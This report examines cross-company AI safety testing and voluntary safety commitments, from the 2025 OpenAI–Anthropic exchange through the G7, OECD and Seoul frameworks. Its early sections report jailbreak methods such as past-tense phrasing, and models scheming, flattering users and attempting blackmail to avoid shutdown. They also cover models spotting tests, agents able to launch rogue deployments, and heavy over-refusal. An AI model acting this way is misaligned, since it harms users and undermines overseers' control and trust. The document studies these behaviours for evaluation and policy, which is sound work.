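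To test jailbreaks, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. The reasoning models, including Claude, resisted most attempts, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak. Claude's main weakness was requests phrased in the past tense. When asked which tactics for promoting racism had worked best in the past, both Claude models answered, but o3 and o4-mini did not.

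The companies' models differed most clearly in hallucination, which is when a model states something false as fact. OpenAI asked the models factual questions without letting them search the web, and the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more things up. The Claude models could still be wrong when they did answer. In one test, Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the music questions and got only a quarter of the rest right.

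In that same test, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed mainly in how often they answered. This makes them hard to rank, because the order depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 questions out of 100, a bold model answers 90, and both are right half the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, the cautious model scores 15 − 15*k* and the bold one 45 − 45*k*. The bold model wins when *k* is below 1, and the cautious model wins when *k* is above 1. Claude's caution is therefore a strength or a weakness depending on *k*, which might be close to zero for a pub quiz but should be very large for questions about drug doses.

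OpenAI also tested for scheming, meaning that a model secretly breaks rules or lies about what it has done. It used 13 scenarios designed with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and ran each 100 times. In one, a model could get access to a powerful tool only by promising not to use it, and then had a strong reason to break the promise. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on schemed noticeably more. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

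Anthropic relied more on long, open-ended conversations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated interactions, and an investigator agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand to see whether a model would choose to do something harmful.

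In Anthropic's tests, Claude and o3 were far less likely than the other three OpenAI models to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks. Those three often helped after little more than a direct request. All the models sometimes flattered users or told them what they wanted to hear, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to eventually endorse a user's delusions. Every model would attempt blackmail to avoid a shutdown when the scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. On most measures, o3 behaved better than Opus 4.

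That last result makes it unlikely that Anthropic simply tilted its tests in its own favour. But Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, so some bias could remain in the results for the other three OpenAI models.

### Why the scores do not rank the companies

OpenAI's o4-mini did well on the company's own jailbreak test but badly on Anthropic's misuse test. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies found reasoning models such as o4-mini resistant to jailbreaks, but it left out the more worrying misuse result. The results probably differ because OpenAI's test disguised its forbidden questions, while Anthropic's often put plain requests to a model whose system prompt was permissive. A model can learn to recognize disguised requests and still help someone who appears to have permission.

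The companies reached different conclusions about whose models refuse too much. OpenAI found that Claude refused far more factual questions, while Anthropic found that o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4% in extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Both findings can be right, because a model that is cautious about factual questions may not be cautious about unusual requests.

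The way OpenAI built its tests also distorted the comparison. For the test of conflicting instructions, human testers searched for conversations that broke particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. If two models each had 100 weaknesses and shared none, a test built from the first model's weaknesses would give it a score of zero and the second a perfect score, although they are equally weak. OpenAI acknowledged that this made Claude's good result less surprising. It had also developed nearly all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models.

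Differences in familiarity bias the results in the opposite direction. A company knows how to get the best from its own models and is more likely to use a rival's badly. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some also needed a feature that lets the tester write the start of a model's answer, which OpenAI does not offer to outsiders. Nobody measured the size of either bias, so it's not possible to correct the scores for them.

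Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI told models to act as a maths tutor who never reveals the answer, then had users try to extract it. In this test, Sonnet 4 with reasoning off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. OpenAI's models accept a separate message from the developer, and including it raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out of the main comparison. That made the conditions more similar, but it tested OpenAI's models in a weaker configuration than a careful business would use.

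Finally, OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent jailbreak failures and concluded that errors by the automated grader caused most of the small gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. The grader detected blunt refusals but often missed polite redirections, which Claude used more. For example, in response to a prompt about how a landlord could disguise discrimination, Opus 4 explained lawful ways to screen tenants, and the grader counted this as a failure.

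### What the companies learned, and the repeat that fell through

OpenAI took the results as support for its work on reasoning models and said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities. This interpretation was slightly convenient for OpenAI, which had just released GPT-5 and said the model improved on several of the same weaknesses. More usefully, it noted that some of Anthropic's scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, covered situations its own tests had missed. It also wanted more standardised testing tools and suggested that government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI could help.

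Anthropic concluded that it was not acutely worried about high-stakes sabotage by any of the models, but it remained somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery in all of them except o3. It also decided to publish test materials for people outside the two companies to use.

Both companies gained something from the exchange, but they have not published another. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to a new agreement. According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, the deal reached the contracts stage before it collapsed. Ehsan sees the collapse as a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. That goes too far, because the 2025 exchange was voluntary and it happened. But that exchange covered models that anyone could already buy,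 so neither company had to reveal much.

A company can also test its rivals' public models without asking them. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic (2026) described simulations it had run on models from six developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. These tests covered far more of the industry than the exchange did, but the rivals did not test Anthropic's models in return, and Anthropic chose all the scenarios.

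### One test for everyone: AILuminate

A common benchmark solves part of this problem by giving every model the same questions and the same grader. The best-developed example for everyday product safety is AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on it, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). The benchmark covers twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate, suicide and self-harm, privacy violations and weapons of mass destruction.

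For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts, which developers can use to find and fix weaknesses, and another 12,000 that it keeps private for the official test. The private prompts guard against training to the test, as Hassabis's secret tests would. KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* notes that the developers did not get access to the grading model either. That grader combines several open models that MLCommons tuned to work together to detect unsafe answers.

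A model's final grade depends on the share of its answers that break the benchmark's rules. MLCommons compares this violation rate with that of a reference model, a composite of the two safest small open models on the test. A model earns "Very Good" if its rate is less than half the reference's, "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times the reference's, "Fair" if it is up to three times, and "Poor" if it is higher. "Excellent" requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of answers, or fewer than 12 in 12,000, regardless of the reference's rate.

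Suppose the reference model breaks the rules in 2% of its answers. Another model with the same rate gets "Good". If better small models later bring the reference down to 1%, the second model has twice as many violations as the reference and falls to "Fair", although it has not changed. The moving reference encourages developers to keep up, but a regulator would want a grade to mean the same thing from year to year. The fixed limit for "Excellent" would be easier to write into law.

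A common grader also does not guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers 1% of the time, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the first model's safe answers and 4% of the second's, perhaps because the second redirects requests politely instead of refusing. The measured rates are then about 3% and 5%, and the entire gap comes from the grader's errors. These errors matter more as models become more cautious, because real violations make up a smaller share of the flagged answers. People would have to check samples from each model separately to measure how often the grader is wrong about each one.

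AILuminate's larger limitation is that it sends a model single prompts, whereas many of Anthropic's worrying results appeared in long conversations or when a model could act on its own. MLCommons has drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark, but neither benchmark would show whether a model could sabotage the company that runs it. A good grade is therefore weak evidence about a frontier model's most dangerous abilities, though it is useful for assessing a customer service chatbot. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns buyers not to rely on the benchmark alone.

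### One evaluator inside several companies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried a third design. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. Neither the 2025 exchange nor AILuminate provided comparable access or information.

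METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at whether agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not one that would survive serious efforts to shut it down. It expected this to change within months as models improved.

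METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their secrets it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but could not block it, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. However, a company could withdraw silently at any time before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether any companies started besides the four that finished.

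METR was unusually open about its other compromises. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. However, companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on companies for future access has a reason to be lenient even if it isn't paid.

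METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026 and has meanwhile gained deeper access to individual companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations that would work inside OpenAI. METR now works inside both companies from the 2025 exchange, which makes a fair comparison more feasible than when they tested each other.

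### What a standing arrangement would have to settle

| | 2025 exchange | AILuminate | METR's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | A competitor | An industry consortium | An outside non-profit |
| Access | Released models, with some safeguards relaxed | Answers to single prompts | Internal models, raw reasoning and company information |
| Comparison | Same tests within each report, but built around the tester's models | Same prompts and grader for all | Same questions, but no ranking |
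| Publication | Each tester published its own results | MLCommons publishes grades | The evaluator published, after companies cleared their secrets |

Cross-company testing first requires access to the other company's models. Public access is enough to test how a released model treats its users, but not to assess the risks a company takes by using a stronger model internally. Public access also depends on the developer's willingness to keep providing it. In August 2025, the month the companies published their exchange, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Safety testers would need accounts that companies could not close over a commercial dispute.

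They would also need enough time. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own capability thresholds. A standing arrangement would have to set a minimum testing period, with more time for harder tests.

Deeper access can expose company secrets. Competitors cannot safely inspect each other's unreleased models, so an outside evaluator is better suited to that work. But attackers can target evaluators too, as Nguyen and colleagues warned. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May, including through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

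Secrecy can also keep the public from checking the evaluator's conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from that internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from their review. A few weeks later, METR had much deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but it disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, and possibly a safety concern as well, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator see the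 unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it agrees.

Comparable settings are easier to arrange, as long as the testers decide what they are comparing. Identical settings show how models behave under the same conditions, while letting each developer choose its best settings shows what a careful customer would get. A fair test could report both, along with the prompts, the reasoning mode and any safeguards that were turned off. For dangerous abilities, it should report the most capable configuration the testers could find, because an attacker will look for it too.

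Training to the test is harder to prevent. AILuminate's split between public and private prompts helps detect it, since a model that does much better on the public prompts has probably learned the questions. But testing a model through a company's own API reveals the private prompts to that company. The company would have to promise not to keep or train on them, and the tester would still need to replace them regularly. Anthropic's decision to publish test materials lets outsiders repeat the tests, but it also lets developers train on them.

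Secret questions also don't help much if a model can tell that it is taking a test. In OpenAI's scheming scenarios, both o3 and Opus 4 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and they may have behaved better as a result. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is hard to know whether training has made models safer or taught them to do well on safety benchmarks. Like Nguyen and colleagues, Cotra considers the science of testing unsettled, especially for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and thinks that talk of auditing is moving faster than the science. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that even ability is becoming harder to measure on AI research tasks. A standard that names one fixed test will probably be out of date within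 a few model releases, so standards should name the risk and let the testers update the test.

Someone must also have the right to publish the results. Rivals may exaggerate each other's failures to win customers, or go easy on each other because they expect the same in return. An outside evaluator has less to gain from either, but METR's pilot shows that companies can still influence what gets published. The simplest protection is to agree on the terms of publication before testing begins, when nobody knows who will do badly. The agreement should let companies correct errors and remove dangerous details, and it should require the evaluator to mark every important redaction and name any company that leaves partway.

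## The 2023 White House pledges and the G7 code of conduct

Two years before OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both promised the US government that they would use outside testers and work towards sharing what they learned about risks. On 21 July 2023, President Biden hosted them at the White House with Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. The seven companies made eight voluntary commitments, according to the announcement archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. By then the Group of Seven (G7) large, rich democracies had adopted a code of conduct with much of the same content, some of it word for word.

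The companies did not have to change much to sign the White House pledges. Transport Topics' *Amazon, Six Other Companies Commit to AI Safeguards* reported that the pledges followed months of behind-the-scenes lobbying and formalised and expanded some measures the leading companies already took. No outside body had to approve a model before release. JD Supra's *Busy Week in AI* noted that the pledges also had no enforcement mechanism, although the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might investigate a major violation or a false claim of compliance.

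### What the companies promised

The companies promised to test their models, share information about risks, protect their models from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is a few pages long, and its exact wording matters.

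It is unclear which models the testing pledge covers. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which includes GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the pledges soon covered almost every leading model. If it means the day of each release, they cover only a model more powerful than everything already released, and a company that always came second would never have to test its models under the pledge. The named examples make the first reading more natural, but the text doesn't rule out the second.

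The eight companies that joined in September signed a different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). In it, the comparison is with the signing company's own most advanced model, which makes more sense for companies that trail the frontier. It also added exceptions. Companies would consider each risk "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would test and share information in ways consistent with their contracts. In principle, a company could avoid sharing something by signing a contract that prevents it from doing so.

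The companies committed to internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out how it fails or what harm it could do. The tests are meant to cover risks including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias. But companies only have to red-team "major public releases", so models they use only internally aren't covered. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out a more serious gap: the commitments don't explicitly tie the decision to release a model to its test results. A company could find a serious danger, publish the finding and release the model anyway. That would seem to conflict with the document's introduction, which describes a duty to make products safe before releasing them, but it would not clearly break the red-teaming commitment.

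The seven companies pledged to "work toward" information sharing. The firmest part of this pledge is a commitment to establish or join a forum that develops shared safety standards. Four of the companies did so within days by launching the Frontier Model Forum. Under the pledge, such a forum "can" pass on warnings about dangerous abilities or ways around safeguards, but members don't have to supply any.

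The third commitment protects model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The companies promised to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, to store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and to look for insider threats as carefully as they do for their most valuable trade secrets. This last standard varies by company, so a company with weak security can meet it while protecting its weights just as weakly. The commitment covers only unreleased weights. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies agreed to release weights "only when intended", without saying how they would decide. Meta, which had published the weights of some of its best models, could therefore sign the same text as companies that kept theirs secret.

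The labelling commitment has the most obvious gap, because it covers audio and images but not text. Ee and O'Brien observed that this leaves out written disinformation, although the White House announcement referred broadly to AI-generated content. Even for images, a company only has to label the output of systems introduced after it develops a watermark or another way to record where content came from, and it has no deadline for developing one. Some vagueness was probably unavoidable, since seven companies with different businesses had to agree to the same wording.

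### The Hiroshima code

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and used it to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a negotiation on common rules for advanced AI. On 7 September the G7's ministers announced plans for a code of conduct, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the leaders welcomed the finished text on 30 October. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Unlike the pledges, it is guidance from governments to any organisation that develops advanced AI, including universities. Companies may endorse it, but they did not sign it individually.

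| | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for major public releases | Internal and independent external testing at several points, especially before deployment | Kept most of the risks. Widened the timing and added risks such as nuclear weapons and threats to democracy. Weakened "significant attention" to attention "as appropriate" |
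| Weight security | Secure storage, an insider threat programme, and access only for staff whose jobs require it | Secure storage with limited access and an insider threat programme, plus protection for servers, algorithms and datasets | Kept the trade secret standard. Widened what companies should protect. Dropped the rule that access depends on a person's job |
| Labelling | Watermarks or records of origin for audio and images, and tools to recognise them | Ways to identify AI-generated content in general, and labels when people are dealing with an AI system | Kept the identifier for the model or service. Widened the content covered. Weakened the duty to what is "technically feasible" |

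The G7 mostly broadened the scope of the pledges and weakened their wording. The companies wrote that they "will" develop tools to recognise images made by their own systems, while the G7 wrote that organisations should "endeavor" to do so. The weaker wording can cancel out the broader scope. For example, the labelling clause's main addition is text, but watermarking text was technically difficult, so a company could accept the clause and then say that labelling text was not feasible.

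The code also includes actions with no real counterpart in the pledges, such as those on copyright and personal data. The most important of these for frontier safety is Action 5, under which organisations should develop, carry out and disclose risk management policies. Such policies would be close to a safety framework, but without capability thresholds.

### Influence or likeness

The similarity between the G7 code and the White House pledges does not alone show that the G7 borrowed from them, since both could reflect a common cause, such as a shared worry about biological weapons. There is better evidence that the White House intended the pledges to contribute to an international code. In July 2023 it said that it would work with allies on one. It had already consulted 20 governments about the pledges, including the other six G7 members, and wanted the pledges to support Japan's work on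 the Hiroshima process.

There is less evidence from the G7 itself that the code drew on the White House pledges. In their statement, the G7 leaders credited their ministers' progress (G7, 2023). According to its text, the code builds on the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and it does not mention the pledges. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the code as building on existing policies across the G7, which would include American policy, but they do not single it out. Inflection, one of the seven original companies to make the pledges, was more direct. Its statement *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* described the code as one that "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July". Inflection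 supported the code but was not one of the governments that adopted it, so this is good evidence of how a signatory of the pledges understood the code and weaker evidence of how officials drafted it.

The wording is the strongest evidence that the G7 code borrowed from the July pledges. Both texts call for insider threat programmes "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Both also include the same aside that hacking abilities can have useful defensive applications and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The code refers to "organizations making these commitments", which is odd in a guidance document but would make sense if it was adapted from the pledges' "companies making this commitment". Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written all this independently. They may both have worked from an earlier draft, but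 direct borrowing is the simplest explanation.

This supports a claim about particular clauses, but it does not show that the pledges caused the G7 to write a code or that the companies chose its contents. The Hiroshima process was already under way in July, and the actions on copyright and personal data must have come from elsewhere.

### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7 promised in the code to develop ways to monitor it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a monitoring mechanism, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, and launched it in February 2025.

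The questions fall under seven themes, which OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and protecting information
- reporting to the public
- internal governance and handling incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- research and investment
- benefits to people and the world

Nineteen organisations had submitted reports by April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The total for the year was 25 reports, including one from a South Korean preparatory school. Only six of the 16 companies that had signed the White House pledges submitted reports, and Meta was not one of them.

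In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version, with separate questions for companies that develop models and those that only use them. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. For example, 26 of the first 31 organisations to use the new form build or deploy AI agents. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of them reported specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

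By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports for the year. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported again, but much of the growth came from small firms and from users of AI such as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to complete the new form, but fewer than half had done so. The French developer Mistral was among those that had not. The OECD will still use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

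According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff do not assess the substance of an organisation's answers. The organisation attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and staff check only that it comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate answers or acting against them, but it would have to learn of this from someone else.

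Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Unmitigated?* that the new form does not ask companies which risks they face, so a company can leave out the danger that matters most. In their study of public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, 85% of the developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes developers that were not publicly listed, so it does not cover all frontier developers. Still, it suggests that companies given an open question about risk will mostly mention familiar ones.

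Voluntary reporting can become a legal requirement. Saeri and colleagues compare it to climate reporting, which began with inconsistent voluntary reports, then acquired a common format and finally became compulsory in some countries. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. This cut followed a legal requirement, so it is poor evidence that a voluntary questionnaire changes behaviour. The questionnaire does already overlap with law, though. OECD's *Bridging frameworks* cites a French safety centre's finding that 80% of the new questions address topics the European Union's rules also cover, and that 58% of those align at least partly. That is a little under half of all the questions, enough for a company to reuse much of its paperwork.

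### Scoring the White House pledges

The White House did not create a questionnaire like the OECD's for its pledges, so outsiders had to judge from public documents whether companies had kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the pledges. They then searched for what each of the 16 companies had published about its own conduct by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and no point if the documents did not show this or the search found no relevant document.

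Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 decisions. The whole team discussed the rest. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vagueness of the pledges. If two people who studied the text closely disagreed this often about whether a company had kept a promise, the company's managers may also be unsure.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, but membership may not be the reason, because they are also among the richest developers and had the most practice at publishing safety documents. The pledges may not have caused the high scores either, since the leading companies were already doing some of what they promised.

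Model weight security had the lowest average score of any commitment, at 17% in the study's summary and 23% in its detailed results. The averages differ because Palantir has a zero in the summary but full marks in the detailed results. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

The best result, 92% for labelling, is inflated because many companies made no audio or image models and earned full marks for having nothing to label. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%. The overall scores count all 30 indicators equally. Only three cover the security of model weights, so a company could leave its weights unprotected and still score 90%.

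### What silence can prove

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company did not necessarily break its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that judging companies on public documents is still fair because the pledges were public and the companies say they support transparency.

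A company's silence about a promise is stronger evidence that it broke the promise if companies that keep it usually publish proof. Suppose that a company is as likely as not to have kept a promise, and that companies that broke it publish no evidence. If 95% of the companies that kept it would publish proof, silence lowers the chance that this one did from 50% to about 5%. If only 10% would, silence lowers it to about 47%. These percentages are invented, but the pledges also differ in how likely a company that kept them would be to publish proof.

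A detailed account of who can access a company's model weights and how it monitors its staff would help a thief, so a score of zero on weight security is weak evidence that the company broke its commitment. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points, which shows that most companies could disclose more than they do.

Rewards for reporting flaws are closer to the first case, because a reward that few people know about will attract few reports. Eight companies scored zero on this measure, and it is hard to think of a good reason to keep such a scheme secret. Salesforce had a public reward scheme but lost the point because it did not specify that its AI systems were included, which may have been a drafting mistake rather than a failure of conduct.

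A company can break the public reporting commitment by publishing nothing. The companies promised that reports on significant new models would include safety evaluations, and only five of the 16 earned the point for this: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The commitment's unclear scope still gives the others a defence. The study scored each company's flagship model, but a July signatory whose best model was behind the industry frontier could argue that it didn't have to publish a report.

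Published claims can mislead too. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by releasing material to the public, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond that. They did give Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies may also have a legal reason to stay quiet. If the Federal Trade Commission is most likely to act on a false claim of compliance, making no claim is safer than making a detailed one.

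Wang and colleagues propose that companies report what they have done to meet each commitment, for instance six months after making it. They also propose that commitments be precise enough for outsiders to verify and adapted to each company's business. A missing report would then break an explicit promise, which would make a company's silence much more informative. The reports would still need checking, as the OECD's experience shows.

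### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the pledges "were not undone", as Wang and colleagues put it. The companies had made them voluntarily, so there was no order to revoke. Under their terms, the pledges were meant to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Congress has passed no such law, and it is unclear from the text whether a state law would count.

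After Biden left office, the government stopped paying attention to the pledges. His officials had called them "an important bridge to government action" and promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but they left no monitoring system for their successors. The documents are now in an archive of the former administration's website. A company that still wants to show it is keeping its word has to do so on its own initiative, as Anthropic did with a page matching its actions to its various commitments. In September 2026, the Trump administration obtained a new set of voluntary promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

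## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The White House pledges did not bar a company from releasing a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced new commitments that addressed this gap. At the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies agreed to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that limit. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how they would do this.

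The signatories came from more countries than the White House group. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax.

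### What the companies signed

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, begins by repeating the White House pledges almost item for item. It has the same promise to "work toward" information sharing, and the labelling promise still leaves out text. The new part is a sequence of four steps:

1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
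2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, and monitor how close the model is to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks within those thresholds.
4. Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, if no safeguards can keep the risks below it, do not develop or deploy the model at all.

The order matters because a company that has already spent heavily on training a model, and perhaps announced a release date, will find it much harder to call the risk intolerable.

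Under the commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the result. Companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check their compliance, so a company can satisfy this clause by saying that no outsiders are involved. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind could argue that it has nothing to assess. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce and explain the change.

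Governments could have limited this freedom. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government. The companies' thresholds were supposed to align with relevant international agreements, so a common limit would have applied to them too. But the Paris summit's declaration contained no thresholds, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it.

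### Where the mechanism came from

METR proposed the mechanism in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and later joined Anthropic, recalled its aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had hoped that companies would work harder on safeguards they had publicly called necessary, because not having them ready would be embarrassing. He had also hoped that governments would find it easier to require practices that several companies had tried, and that testing against agreed thresholds would build consensus about when AI was becoming dangerous.

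Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. A month later the UK government recommended in a paper that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards were not in place. OpenAI published a framework in December that limited development and deployment according to a model's risk level, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) records. Google DeepMind published its own shortly before the Seoul summit. Three of the 16 signatories already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), and the others were promising to produce theirs.

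The Seoul text left out an exception in METR's proposal. METR had suggested that a company might keep going past its own limits if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. According to Karnofsky, a voluntary pause without regulation behind it was never a core goal. Without the exception, the companies' public promise not to develop or deploy went further than the inventors of the mechanism had asked.

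### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's most serious threshold for cyberattacks is a useful example because a model has crossed it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

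A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to do this. It began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work on the model. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stopped until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

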